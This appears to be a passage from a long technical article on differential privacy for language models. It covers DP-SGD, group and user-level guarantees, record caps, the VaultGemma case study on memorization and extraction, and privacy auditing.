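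These results may be compatible. Souly and colleagues' main experiments increased model size and dataset size together, whereas Wei and colleagues also compared models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Larger models memorize more easily, so their size could offset the dilution from additional data. Malicious documents are also written to have a strong effect, unlike Ana's posts, so the number needed for an attack is weak evidence of how many ordinary records reveal a person.

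The thresholds for faces also look more like a fixed number than a share of the training data. For celebrities, they ranged from 371 to 626 photographs, which is less than a factor of two. As a share, the threshold was about 1.6 photographs per million for the latent diffusion model and 0.1 per million for Stable Diffusion 2.1, roughly a 15-fold difference. In the fine-tuning experiment, 250 photographs were 2.5% of the data, a far larger share than in pretraining, yet the number was almost the same. The models and training methods also differ in other ways, so this agreement may be partly a coincidence. Still, developers usually enlarge their models and datasets together, which makes a fixed number the more cautious choice, but they would need to reconsider it for each new model.

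### Ten records about Ana

Suppose a developer removes the copies of Ana's biography, counts everything by or about her, and keeps ten of the remaining 151 records at random. If she put her phone number under all 90 of her posts, about six copies would remain, whereas deduplication alone would have left all 90. If 40 records mention her employer in different words, two or three of them would remain. A model would also have much less opportunity to learn her writing style. The user inference attack on news sites did little better than chance when a site had only five articles in the data.

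The cap is less dependable for a fact that appears only a few times. If three of a person's records contain her home address, there is a 19% chance that at least one stays. The cap doesn't make that record harder to memorize, and a model can memorize a record that appears only once. A lower cap would reduce the chance that the address stays, but even a cap of one could keep a record that contains it.

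For the same reason, a cap alone provides no DP guarantee, which would have to hold whatever Ana's records contain. A cap limits the number of records but not the effect of each one. Suppose one of her ten records contains her phone number, and one training run in ten produces a model that outputs it. Without her records, the chance might be one in ten billion. With a negligible δ, allowing for that difference would require an e^ε of about a billion, or an ε of almost 21. Another record could have an even larger effect, so the cap doesn't guarantee any finite ε. To obtain a guarantee, the developer also has to limit how far each record can move the weights and add enough noise to hide the combined effect of all ten.

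## Differential privacy for everything a person contributed

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits the effect of each record and then adds random noise to hide what remains, two protections that a cap lacks. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the version that most later work builds on. That version's guarantee covers one record, so a developer has to extend it to cover everything that one person contributed.

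### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes two parts of an ordinary training step, how the software picks the batch and what it does with each gradient:

1. The software includes each record in the batch independently, with probability q. With a million records and q = 0.01, a batch has about 10,000.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
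4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size B and updates the weights.
6. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

In symbols, with η as the learning rate,

clip(g) = g / max(1, length of g / C)

new weights = old weights − (η/B) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

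A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². With C = 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8).

Many developers clip gradients to keep ordinary training stable, but they usually clip the average. DP-SGD has to clip each gradient before averaging, since otherwise one very large gradient could determine the direction of the update.

Abadi and colleagues rejected the simpler approach of training normally and adding noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network. A developer would have to add enough noise to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model.

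### Why clipping needs noise

Clipping makes Ana's influence small but still detectable. Suppose a model has a single weight, Ana's clipped gradient is 0.8, and the clipped gradients of the other records in the batch sum to 7.3. An attacker who knows the other records can work out that the sum is 7.3 without Ana's record and 8.1 with it. If the new weight matches a sum of 8.1, the attacker knows her record was in the batch.

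Suppose the set S in the definition of DP contains only the weight that matches 8.1. Training produces that weight with probability 1 if Ana's record is in the batch and 0 if it isn't, and no ε allows that difference unless δ is 1. Random sampling leaves her record out of some batches, but over thousands of steps it will almost certainly be in at least one. The attacker in this example knows a great deal, but DP has to hold even then. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls all the other training data.

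Suppose that C = 1 and the software adds noise with a standard deviation of 4. The noisy sum centers on 8.1 with Ana's record and 7.3 without it, so a result of 9 is only about 7% more likely with her than without her. A result of 100 would be about 100 times as likely with her, but it would almost never occur. Vadhan (2017) points out in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* that this ratio has no upper limit far from the center of a Gaussian distribution. Gaussian noise therefore needs a δ above zero to cover those rare results.

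### The total over thousands of steps

Abadi and colleagues measure what a result reveals by its privacy loss:

privacy loss of result o = log(Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o])

In the example, a result of 9 has a privacy loss of about 0.07. A result of 6 has a loss of about −0.09, since it is slightly more likely without Ana. Because the noise is fresh at every step, positive and negative losses partly cancel, so adding up the worst case for every step would greatly overstate the total.

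Their method, the moments accountant, tracks statistics of the privacy loss called moments, whose bounds add up from step to step. It then finds an ε that the total loss will exceed only with very small probability. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, it gives an ε of about 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training, so the improvement came entirely from better mathematics. Under the moments accountant, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so taking four times as many steps roughly doubles it.

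Sampling accounts for much of the protection. With q = 0.01, any one record is absent from 99% of batches, which reduces the privacy loss from each step roughly a hundredfold.

These calculations assume that the attacker sees the weights after every step, although a developer normally publishes only the final weights. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) gives an example for a very simple model, one with a linear loss, in which assuming that the attacker sees only the final weights lowers ε from 0.806 to 0.291. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024), Ganesh conjectures that the gain for losses like those of neural networks is marginal and may be zero.

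### From one record to k records

Group privacy converts a guarantee for one record into a weaker one for k. To derive the rule, remove Ana's records one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability that training on the full dataset gives a result in S, P₁ the probability after removing one of her records, and so on up to Pₖ. The guarantee for one record applies to each removal:

P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ

P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ

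Putting the second line into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + δ(1 + e^ε)

and after k removals

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) × Pₖ + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

The terms in the last bracket form a geometric series, which sums to (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). So ε becomes kε, and δ becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). Many papers use the slightly looser bound k × e^(kε) × δ. Vadhan (2017), in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy*, notes that the same proof allows 1/(e^ε − 1) in place of the factor k.

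Suppose a developer trains with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹ per record. The last column of the table ignores δ and gives the limit for an attacker who starts with even odds that Ana's records were in the data.

| Ana's records in the training set | ε for all of them | δ for all of them | Highest belief after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with a cap on everything by or about her | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 73.1% |
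| 71, with a cap only on the posts she wrote | 7.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% |
| 400, with no deduplication or cap | 40 | Above 1 | No limit |

With 400 records, the conversion multiplies δ by about 2 × 10¹⁸. A δ above 1 makes the inequality true of any procedure, so a developer who advertised ε = 0.1 would have promised Ana nothing about her data as a whole, although the model might not reveal anything about her. The 71-record case is more misleading because the developer did apply a cap of ten and could truthfully report ε = 1 for her posts.

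### Clipping a whole person at once

The alternative is to clip each person's entire contribution as a unit. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) developed this approach for models that predict the next word on a phone keyboard. They defined neighboring datasets as differing by all of one user's examples and changed the training to match, because they judged a guarantee for single examples insufficient and the generic conversion of that guarantee to many examples impractical.

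One way to apply differential privacy to everything a person contributed builds on federated averaging, a form of federated learning in which each phone takes several ordinary training steps before it sends back the total change in the weights. That change combines everything the phone's owner contributed in that round. The software clips it to a maximum length C, whether the owner typed ten messages or 400, then averages it with the changes from other phones and adds noise.

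They tested the method on Reddit posts by 763,430 users. Sampling about 5,000 users per round gave ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹ and almost no loss of accuracy, but took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary training with 100 users per round. They estimated the accuracy from a run with the same noise but only 100 users per round, because an earlier check with 1,250 users per round had given almost the same accuracy.

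McMahan and colleagues also calculated how much the privacy guarantee improves with more users. With 1,000 users per round and σ = 1, a million rounds of training gave ε = 8.13 for a dataset of a million users and 0.88 for a billion, because each person in the larger dataset takes part in far fewer rounds. The same guarantee is therefore much harder for a hospital or a small forum to achieve than for a company with very many users.

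### Two ways to build a batch

Phones hold their owners' data separately, but a developer with all the data in one place can sample either records or people. In 2024, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues compared these options for fine-tuning language models in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. Chua and colleagues made the same comparison that year, using the Enron emails and book summaries.

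Record sampling keeps DP-SGD almost unchanged:

1. Before training, keep at most k records for each person and pool them.
2. At each step, include each record in the batch with a fixed probability.
3. Compute a gradient for each record and clip it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise, divide by the expected number of records and update the weights.
5. Choose the noise so that the guarantee covers k records at once.

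User sampling puts the person where DP-SGD has the record:

1. At each step, include each person in the batch with a fixed probability.
2. Draw up to k records for each selected person and average their gradients.
3. Clip each person's average to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise, divide by the expected number of people and update the weights.
5. Choose the noise as for ordinary DP-SGD, counting each person as one record.

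The following example has two people with two records each, a model with two weights, and C = 1.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the two records | (3, 4) and (3, −4) | (0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4) |
| Clip each record, then add | (0.6, 0.8) + (0.6, −0.8) = (1.2, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) + (0.3, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.8) |
| Average the records, then clip | (3, 0), clipped to (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.4), no clipping needed |

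Without clipping, Ana's gradients would add up to (6, 0), six times the length of Ben's total. If the software clips each record, the length of her total is 1.2, but it could have reached 2 if both gradients had pointed the same way, so the noise has to be large enough for a total of 2. If the software clips her average instead, the length of her contribution can never exceed 1.

Her gradients also push the second weight in opposite directions, so that part cancels in the average, which has length 3 while each gradient has length 5. When each person's records vary, the average gradient per person tends to be short, so the developer can lower C and add less noise.

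In record sampling, k caps how many of a person's records are ever used. The developer keeps the same ten of Ana's 151 distinct records throughout training and discards the rest. In user sampling, k limits only how many records the software reads each time it selects her, and a larger k does not weaken the guarantee. If the software selected her 20 times and drew ten records each time, it would use about three quarters of the 151. The message with her home address would then probably be used in training, and only the clipping and the noise would protect her.

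User sampling also assumes that each record belongs to one person. If a message counts as both Ana's and her friend's, removing Ana from the data changes her friend's average too, and clipping Ana's average doesn't limit that change. The broader attribution rules for shared records therefore work better with record sampling.

### A tighter calculation for record sampling

Researchers long expected record sampling to do badly because the generic conversion required so much noise. In that conversion, ε grows in proportion to k, but δ grows exponentially. The developer therefore needs a far smaller δ for each record to get an acceptable δ for all of Ana's records. For 71 records, each at ε = 0.1, a final δ of 10⁻⁹ would require a starting δ of about 10⁻¹³. But for the same training, a smaller δ means a larger ε, which makes δ grow even more in the conversion and requires a still smaller starting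 value. For a fixed amount of noise and a fixed final δ, the ε from this calculation grows exponentially with k.

The generic conversion is wasteful because it uses only the final ε and δ and ignores how the training works. It has to allow for a procedure in which all k records act together every time. In DP-SGD they rarely do. If Ana has ten records and each enters a batch with probability 1%, the chances are:

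| Ana's records in the batch | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 90.4% |
| One | 9.1% |
| Two or more | 0.4% |

Ganesh proved that the worst case for one step is Gaussian noise whose center shifts by C times the number of her records in the batch, where that number follows exactly these probabilities. Software can compute the distribution of the privacy loss for one such step and compose it across all training steps. The resulting bound is tight, meaning that for some dataset and loss function, an attacker who saw the weights after every step could learn exactly as much as the bound allows.

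Charles and colleagues used this calculation for record sampling. With 2,000 steps and a 1% sampling rate, ε grew almost linearly with the cap. In the same setting with σ = 1, the standard software for the generic conversion returned an infinite ε for nine or more records, because the δ it needed was too small for the computer to handle. Ganesh found that the tight value stayed close to k times the ε for one record, even at an ε of about 50.

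In Ganesh's comparison, the ε for k records is at least k times the ε for one record. Better accounting makes a cap of ten records per person practical, but covering 400 records still requires far more noise or a much larger ε. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024) approach the same problem by analyzing sampling and group privacy together in *Group Privacy Amplification and Unified Amplification by Subsampling for Rényi Differential Privacy*, and Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2025) derive tight bounds with a technique of their own in *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd*.

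### How to choose the cap

Record sampling involves the same trade-off between lost data and added noise as publishing a total. Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on two datasets: posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and news articles from 8,759 websites, with each site counted as one user. The best caps were about 128 records per user for Stack Overflow and 16 for the news articles, almost exactly each dataset's median. Similar caps worked for different values of ε and different amounts of computation, so they recommend setting the cap at the median.

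This rule may not hold everywhere. Amin and colleagues had found that a fixed percentile worked well for one ε and badly for others when publishing totals. The results of Chua and colleagues also fit the median poorly:

| Dataset | Median records per unit | Best cap, ε = 1 | Best cap, ε = 3 | Best cap, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Book summaries | 28.5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

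The differences between caps were mostly small, especially for the book summaries. The software repeated records for anyone who had fewer than the cap, which may have made high caps look worse. The median is a reasonable starting point when a developer can't do several training runs, but the evidence for it comes mainly from two large datasets.

The choice of which records to keep also matters. For the Enron emails, keeping each sender's longest messages worked better than choosing messages at random. For user sampling, Chua and colleagues got the best results by joining all of a person's text and drawing random stretches from it, which can span two records.

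In user sampling, the developer divides a fixed amount of computation between people and records per person. With a budget of 1,024 gradients per step, the batch could have 1,024 people with one record each or 64 people with 16 each. Charles and colleagues start with small numbers and repeatedly double one or the other:

- Doubling the records per person shortens the average gradients. If a person's gradients are unrelated, the average shrinks by about 29%. If they are identical, it doesn't shrink at all.
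- Doubling the number of people spreads the noise over a larger batch. The developer can calculate this gain without training anything.

The method repeatedly doubles either the number of people or the number of records used from each, whichever reduces the noise more, until it reaches the compute budget. The effect of using more records per person is estimated by measuring gradients from a sample of users on the pretrained model. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was best to raise the number of people to 512 before using more than one record from each. Even with the largest budgets, the best number of records per person was at most a tenth of the number of people.

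These measurements can reveal something about the private data, just as a cap based on exact counts can. People often choose C by trying several values on that data, but Charles and colleagues acknowledge that this is not private either.

### When each method works better

User sampling usually did better than record sampling. On Stack Overflow, it did at least as well in every setting that Charles and colleagues tested, with the largest advantage at small ε and high computation. On the news articles, it did better in many settings but not all. Extra computation helped user sampling more, while a larger number of users helped record sampling more. In a 2025 summary of this work, Ganesh and Charles write that record sampling can do better on the news data when computation is low or privacy is strong, but the claim about strong privacy conflicts with the 2024 results.

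Chua and colleagues found that user sampling gave lower perplexity than record sampling in seven of eight comparisons, by less than 1% each time. Because the gap is so small, ease of implementation may matter more. Record sampling needs few changes to existing DP software, whereas user sampling may require a new system for loading data. But record sampling was more sensitive to the choice of C.

The pattern arises from how much a person's records differ. Suppose Ana has ten records and both methods sample at 1%. User sampling includes all ten records in 1% of batches and none in the rest. Record sampling includes just one of her records in about 9% of batches and rarely includes more. If all ten gradients point in the same direction, the rare large contribution is harder to hide than the frequent small ones. Charles and colleagues conjecture that record sampling never needs more noise than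 user sampling in this situation, and they proved a weaker version. If the gradients are unrelated, the average of ten is about a third as long as one of them, so the developer can reduce C accordingly, which gives user sampling the advantage.

By this logic, user sampling suits Ana's 90 posts on different subjects but not her 250 identical biographies. If the developer skipped deduplication, the biography would dominate her average gradient. The guarantee would still hold, but the model would learn less from the rest of her writing.

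### People with many records and people with few

A single cap of k records per person treats everyone as if they had k records. Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues, in *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, studied this problem with 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, who had between 1 and 92 images each. A low cap discards most of the images from patients with long histories, while a high cap forces very strict protection on the image of a patient who has only one.

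One solution is to give each person the same total ε and divide it by the number of records that person actually has. If the total is 8, a patient with one X-ray can use all 8 on it, while a patient with eight X-rays gets about 1 for each. For people with many images, the software enforces the smaller shares by either sampling their records less often or giving those records a lower clipping limit.

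The experiments used a disease classifier, not a generative model. With a single cap, accuracy fell as the cap rose, but with individual shares it barely depended on the cap and was close to the accuracy of training that protected only single images. The two ways of enforcing the shares did about equally well.

The method treats the number of records per person as public. Kaiser and colleagues consider that acceptable in most cases, but the number can be revealing in medicine, where having 92 X-rays suggests a serious illness. They considered keeping the numbers private by removing a patient's records once that patient's total was used up, but did not pursue this because models tend to forget data that is removed partway through training.

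User sampling handles unequal numbers of records more simply, since it clips each person's average regardless of how many records they have. McMahan and colleagues also gave less weight to people with few records. A person with n records gets a weight of n/w, capped at 1, for a chosen w. With w = 10, someone with five records gets half the weight of Ana, whose 151 records give her the same weight as ten would. Kaiser and colleagues have not yet compared their method with user sampling.

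### Removing people who differ from the rest

Theorists have proposed methods that should need much less noise. Chua and colleagues tested one by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu, which has the best known theoretical guarantee for its class of problems. The method relies on the idea that if everyone's average gradient is nearly the same, removing one person hardly changes the total.

At each step, the software counts how many pairs of people have average gradients within τ of each other. It then uses a noisy test to check whether most of these averages are close together, and stops training if they are not. Otherwise, it removes any average that is far from more than half of the others, keeps any that is close to at least two thirds, and randomly keeps or removes those in between. Finally, it adds noise in proportion to τ instead of C.

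The proof assumes that all records are independent draws from the same source. With enough records per person, everyone's average would then settle near the same value. Real people write about different things, and many have only a few records. In Chua and colleagues' tests, the method reduced the noise only when τ was less than a tenth of C. On both of their datasets, τ was about as large as C, so the method had no advantage.

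Even if that method had worked, it would have tended to exclude the people with the most distinctive writing. Removing them would protect them, since they are the easiest for a user inference attack to detect, but the model would learn nothing from them. Another theoretical method searches for a part of the dataset on which training remains stable when one person's data is removed. Charles and colleagues point out that this search can take far too long to be practical for language models.

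### Random sampling in proofs, shuffling in practice

The calculations above assume Poisson sampling, in which the software decides independently at every step whether to include each record or person, so batch sizes vary. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into batches of equal size and goes through them in order. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch in 2016, and it is also present in both 2024 comparisons of record and user sampling.

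The difference matters because Poisson sampling creates uncertainty about whether a record was used at all. With q = 0.01, Ana's record has a 37% chance of not being in any of 100 consecutive batches. With shuffling, it is in exactly one of them, which leaves the attacker less uncertain. Lynn Chua and several of the same colleagues showed in a separate 2024 paper that shuffling's true guarantee can be substantially weaker than the one calculated for Poisson sampling.

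Equal batch sizes also affect how much noise is needed when the sampling is truly random. If every batch must have exactly 500 records, including one of Ana's means leaving out someone else's, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. Ganesh's calculation for this case requires about twice as much noise for the same ε.

Charles and colleagues consider shuffling acceptable for comparing two methods that both use it, but not for reporting a guarantee on sensitive data. Their figures for the news articles also assume ten times as many websites as the dataset contained. The values of ε in these experiments are therefore useful for ranking the methods, but they are not privacy guarantees for the people in the data.

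To make such a promise, a developer can build the batches by Poisson sampling, as the proof assumes, or use algorithms that correlate the noise between steps so that some of it cancels over time. These algorithms can give a guarantee without random sampling, which makes them suitable for training on phones that are not always available. Companies already use them to train keyboard models with user-level DP.

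## What a privately pretrained model still reproduces

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, trained with differential privacy (DP) from the first step. It was then the largest such model that anyone could download, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Its privacy unit is a stretch of text, so it is a good test of what a record-level guarantee does not protect for people who appear in many records.

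### A guarantee for 1,024 tokens

Google trained VaultGemma on the same data as its earlier model Gemma 2. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, mostly from English web pages, code and scientific articles, and Google had already filtered out some personal information. The privacy guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence of training text, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The neighboring dataset D′ is the same data with one sequence blanked out.

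Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. Each of the 100,000 training steps drew about 518,000 of them at random, so an average sequence entered about four batches. Each time, the software added the sequence's clipped gradient to half a million others, along with noise whose standard deviation was about 0.61 times the clipping limit. That noise is too small to hide a sequence that was in every batch, so the guarantee depends mainly on how rarely each sequence is drawn.

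Training also samples data the way the privacy proof assumes, unlike in many DP experiments. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a blog post, also titled *VaultGemma*, that Google's engineers first loaded the data in uniform batches but switched to Poisson sampling. The engineers kept the batches the same size by padding the small ones and trimming the large ones.

The value of δ is less reassuring because, by the count above, it is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. The published ε and δ alone would therefore not rule out a procedure that printed one random sequence in full. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way, because the same training also satisfies the definition with a far smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

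Private pretraining protects a secret well if it occurs in only one sequence. If a model trained without the sequence would output the phone number in it once in ten billion tries, the chance stays below one in a billion when the sequence is included. The possible increase is much larger for facts that are easy to guess. With ε = 2, a model that would have given the right answer 10% of the time could give it up to 74% of the time. Sinha and McKenna's statement that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence is therefore too strong for such facts.

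### Packed documents and repeated ones

The guarantee applies to each sequence, and the software split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. If Ana wrote a post of 3,000 tokens, it would take up at least three sequences, each with its own guarantee. If two of her short posts landed in the same sequence, a single guarantee would cover both.

Google also gave its better sources more weight, so it could sample a document from them more than once. It sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times, but the maximum was seven. Each copy counts as a separate unit. The table applies the generic group privacy conversion to text that occurs in several sequences. Its last column is for a random string of 20 hexadecimal characters, which a model has practically no chance of guessing.

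| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ | Highest chance that training produces a model that completes the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 9 billion |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 48,000 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 | 46% |
| 13 | 26 | Above 1 | No limit |

With seven copies of a document in the training data, the multiplier in the differential privacy formula rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. An attacker who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the document was in the data could end up thinking it more likely than not.

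These worst-case bounds are probably far from what happened. In VaultGemma's training, the chance that any two of the seven copies ever entered the same batch was about 0.3%, so a calculation that accounted for this would give a stronger guarantee.

Repetition also comes from sources other than Google's sampling. Ana's 250 biographies come from 250 websites, and the conversion would give them an ε of at least 500 even if the software sampled each one only once.

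### No memorization in a million samples

Google tested VaultGemma on roughly a million passages sampled evenly across its training data sources. The usual extraction test gives the model 50 tokens from a passage and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, and Google counted both exact matches and approximate ones, in which up to 10% of the text differed. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, had reproduced some of its training data.

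A result of zero in a million is strong evidence about typical text. If the sample had been a simple random draw, this result would show with 95% confidence that the model completes fewer than about three sequences in a million. That limit would still allow about 38,000 completed sequences among 12.7 billion. A random sample also contains few of the heavily copied passages that models memorize most.

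Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for passages that Google's sample was likely to miss. They used an existing benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, the public dataset behind the GPT-Neo models. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same 50. The benchmark excludes endings that merely repeat themselves or copy something from the prompt. After the passages were converted to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 remained.

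| Model | Trained with DP | Exact match | Match within 10% | Exact match in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, 30% fewer than Gemma 2 2B. When a match required 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma's rate was 4.3%, which was 45% lower than Gemma 2 2B's 7.8%. Extra attempts helped an attacker about equally against both models.

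The two results are compatible because Google's describes an average passage, which may occur only once in the data, while the second test used text chosen because it occurs often. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide information that many training sequences contain.

One of Diwan and colleagues' examples fits this explanation well. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that identifies a file, VaultGemma correctly produced the other 20 characters, which no model could guess. By the conversion in the table above, the hash would have to occur in at least 13 training sequences for training to have even a 50% chance of producing a model that could do this. Google's resampling of one document could not account for that many occurrences, but software hashes often appear on many websites.

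It is still odd that Google found nothing, because a million passages of web text and code should include some software licenses and other boilerplate, which models often complete. Google's filters may have removed much of it, but neither paper settles the question.

### How much the 7.6% proves

The benchmark comes from the Pile, and Google has not published VaultGemma's training data. A passage that appears five times in the Pile may appear hundreds of times in Google's dataset, or not at all. The results therefore cannot show how many copies of a text VaultGemma needed to memorize it.

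The lack of a control is a bigger problem. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages in Carlini and colleagues' control test, even though it had not been trained on the Pile. That 6% isn't a baseline for VaultGemma, because the newer benchmark excludes some of the easiest kinds of passage, but it shows that the baseline could be a large part of the 7.6%.

Without a baseline, even the comparison between models is hard to interpret. If any of these models could complete 5% of the passages by prediction alone, memorization would account for the remaining 2.6% in VaultGemma and 5.9% in Gemma 2 2B, and the reduction would be 56% instead of 30%. But VaultGemma is also a weaker model with about half as many weights, so it may complete fewer passages because it predicts text less well. GPT-2 would be a useful control here too, since it performs about as well as VaultGemma on standard benchmarks.

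Diwan and colleagues also searched for personal information by running 200 queries that combined phrases such as "Email address of … is" with common first names. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the output matched a real person. One output gave the full name of a council employee in London, with the right employer and an email address that exists.

The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization. They could not check whether either person was in the training data, and an employee's email address is often easy to construct from a name and an employer. Many of the 200 queries must also have been repeats that added no new evidence, because six phrases and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and the researchers set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

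Details about council staff can appear on many pages, so VaultGemma could have memorized them without breaking its guarantee. The hash is better evidence of memorization than the personal details, though reproducing it harms nobody. Together, the tests suggest that DP pretraining greatly reduces the risk that a model will reproduce text that occurs once, such as a single message with Ana's address, but protects her biography much less.

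### Private fine-tuning on an unprotected base

Pretraining with DP is expensive, so many developers take a model that someone else pretrained without DP and use DP only for fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024) criticized this practice in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, questioning whether a model built on text scraped from the web should be called "private" at all.

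Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model on its patients' notes, with a guarantee of ε = 1 for each patient. The guarantee covers only the notes, because the downloaded weights are the same whether the hospital trains on D or D′. If the original model had memorized Ana's phone number from a forum, the fine-tuned model may still output it, with or without any one patient's notes. The hospital's statement about its patients would be true, but a member of the public who heard that the model was "differentially private" might reasonably think the guarantee covered her too.

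Sinha and colleagues cite this criticism as a reason for training VaultGemma with DP throughout. They add that the risk is greater when anyone can download the weights and search them for training data.

Some developers treat web pages as public data that needs no protection. That works for an official staff directory, but not for a message that a friend posted about Ana without her knowledge. Tramèr and colleagues warn that describing models pretrained on such data as private could damage trust in differential privacy. They add that the largest pretrained models may not run on people's own devices, so using one can mean sending private data to another company, which could be a net loss for privacy.

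Private fine-tuning is still useful despite this criticism, because medical notes are usually more sensitive than web text and a guarantee that covers only the notes still protects them. A developer can avoid the confusion by stating which data the guarantee covers and which it leaves out. VaultGemma also needs a small note of this kind, because Google reused a tokenizer it had built without DP.

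### Testing the software behind a guarantee

A proof applies to an algorithm, but the software that runs it may contain mistakes. VaultGemma's software computed each update in 64 parts and added separate noise to each. For the total noise to be right, the noise in each part needs one eighth of the full standard deviation, because variances add and 64 × (1/8)² = 1. If a programmer divided by 64 instead of 8, the total noise would be one eighth of what the proof requires. Nothing would look wrong, and the model would probably perform slightly better.

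An audit searches for such mistakes by attacking the training procedure. The auditor invents many canaries, plants some of them in the training data, and then tries to tell from the finished model which ones were there. Since DP limits the detection rate at any given false positive rate, the auditor's results put a lower limit on the true ε:

ε ≥ log((detection rate − δ) / false positive rate)

Under a guarantee of ε = 2, an auditor with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 7.4% of the planted canaries. If the auditor reliably detected 30%, the true ε would be at least 3.4, and the stated guarantee would be false.

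The simplest way to measure these rates is to train many models with and without a canary, but this would be too expensive for a model that needed 2,048 specialized chips. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a method that needs only one run. The auditor creates many different canaries, tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and later guesses which were included. Leaving δ aside, ε = 2 means that each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right. If the implementation is correct, an auditor would get at least 99 of 100 guesses right in fewer than one in 20,000 audits.

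Audits have exposed errors in published code. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested an implementation with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true value was more than ten times as large.

A clean audit proves much less, because an audit gives only a lower limit for ε. It can refute a guarantee but never confirm one. If the auditor gets 55 of 100 guesses right, hardly better than chance, the noise may be correct, or it may be far too weak and the attack too crude to exploit it. To be confident that the guarantee holds, a developer still needs a correct proof and code that others can inspect. A clean result from a powerful attack is useful supporting evidence, mostly because it makes gross errors unlikely.

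The result also applies only to the unit tested. If each canary occurs once, the audit measures protection for one sequence. To measure protection for a person, the auditor could invent someone, plant ten different records about that person and try to detect the whole group. Similarly, planting the same canary in seven sequences would give a realistic measure of the case where the generic conversion allows ε = 14.

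The VaultGemma report describes the extraction test but no audit of this kind. Outsiders can run extraction tests on the published weights, but only someone who controls the training can plant canaries. Extraction tests are a poor substitute for an audit, because a model can reveal whether a text was in its training data long before it can reproduce that text.

### Official expectations

Regulators and standards bodies have started to ask for evidence about models as well as datasets. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. The guidelines treat ε and the privacy unit as two parts of the same guarantee, which also depends on correct software and the security of the original data.

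By that standard, Google disclosed a great deal. Its report gives ε, δ, the sequence length, the sampling method and the treatment of repeated documents. A reader can work out from these details that the guarantee doesn't cover a whole person. Sinha and McKenna write that user-level DP would be better for data that clearly maps to users, but web text doesn't map to users that way.

European data protection law uses a different criterion, whether a model contains personal data at all. In an opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It said national authorities should judge each claim of anonymity individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set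 must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

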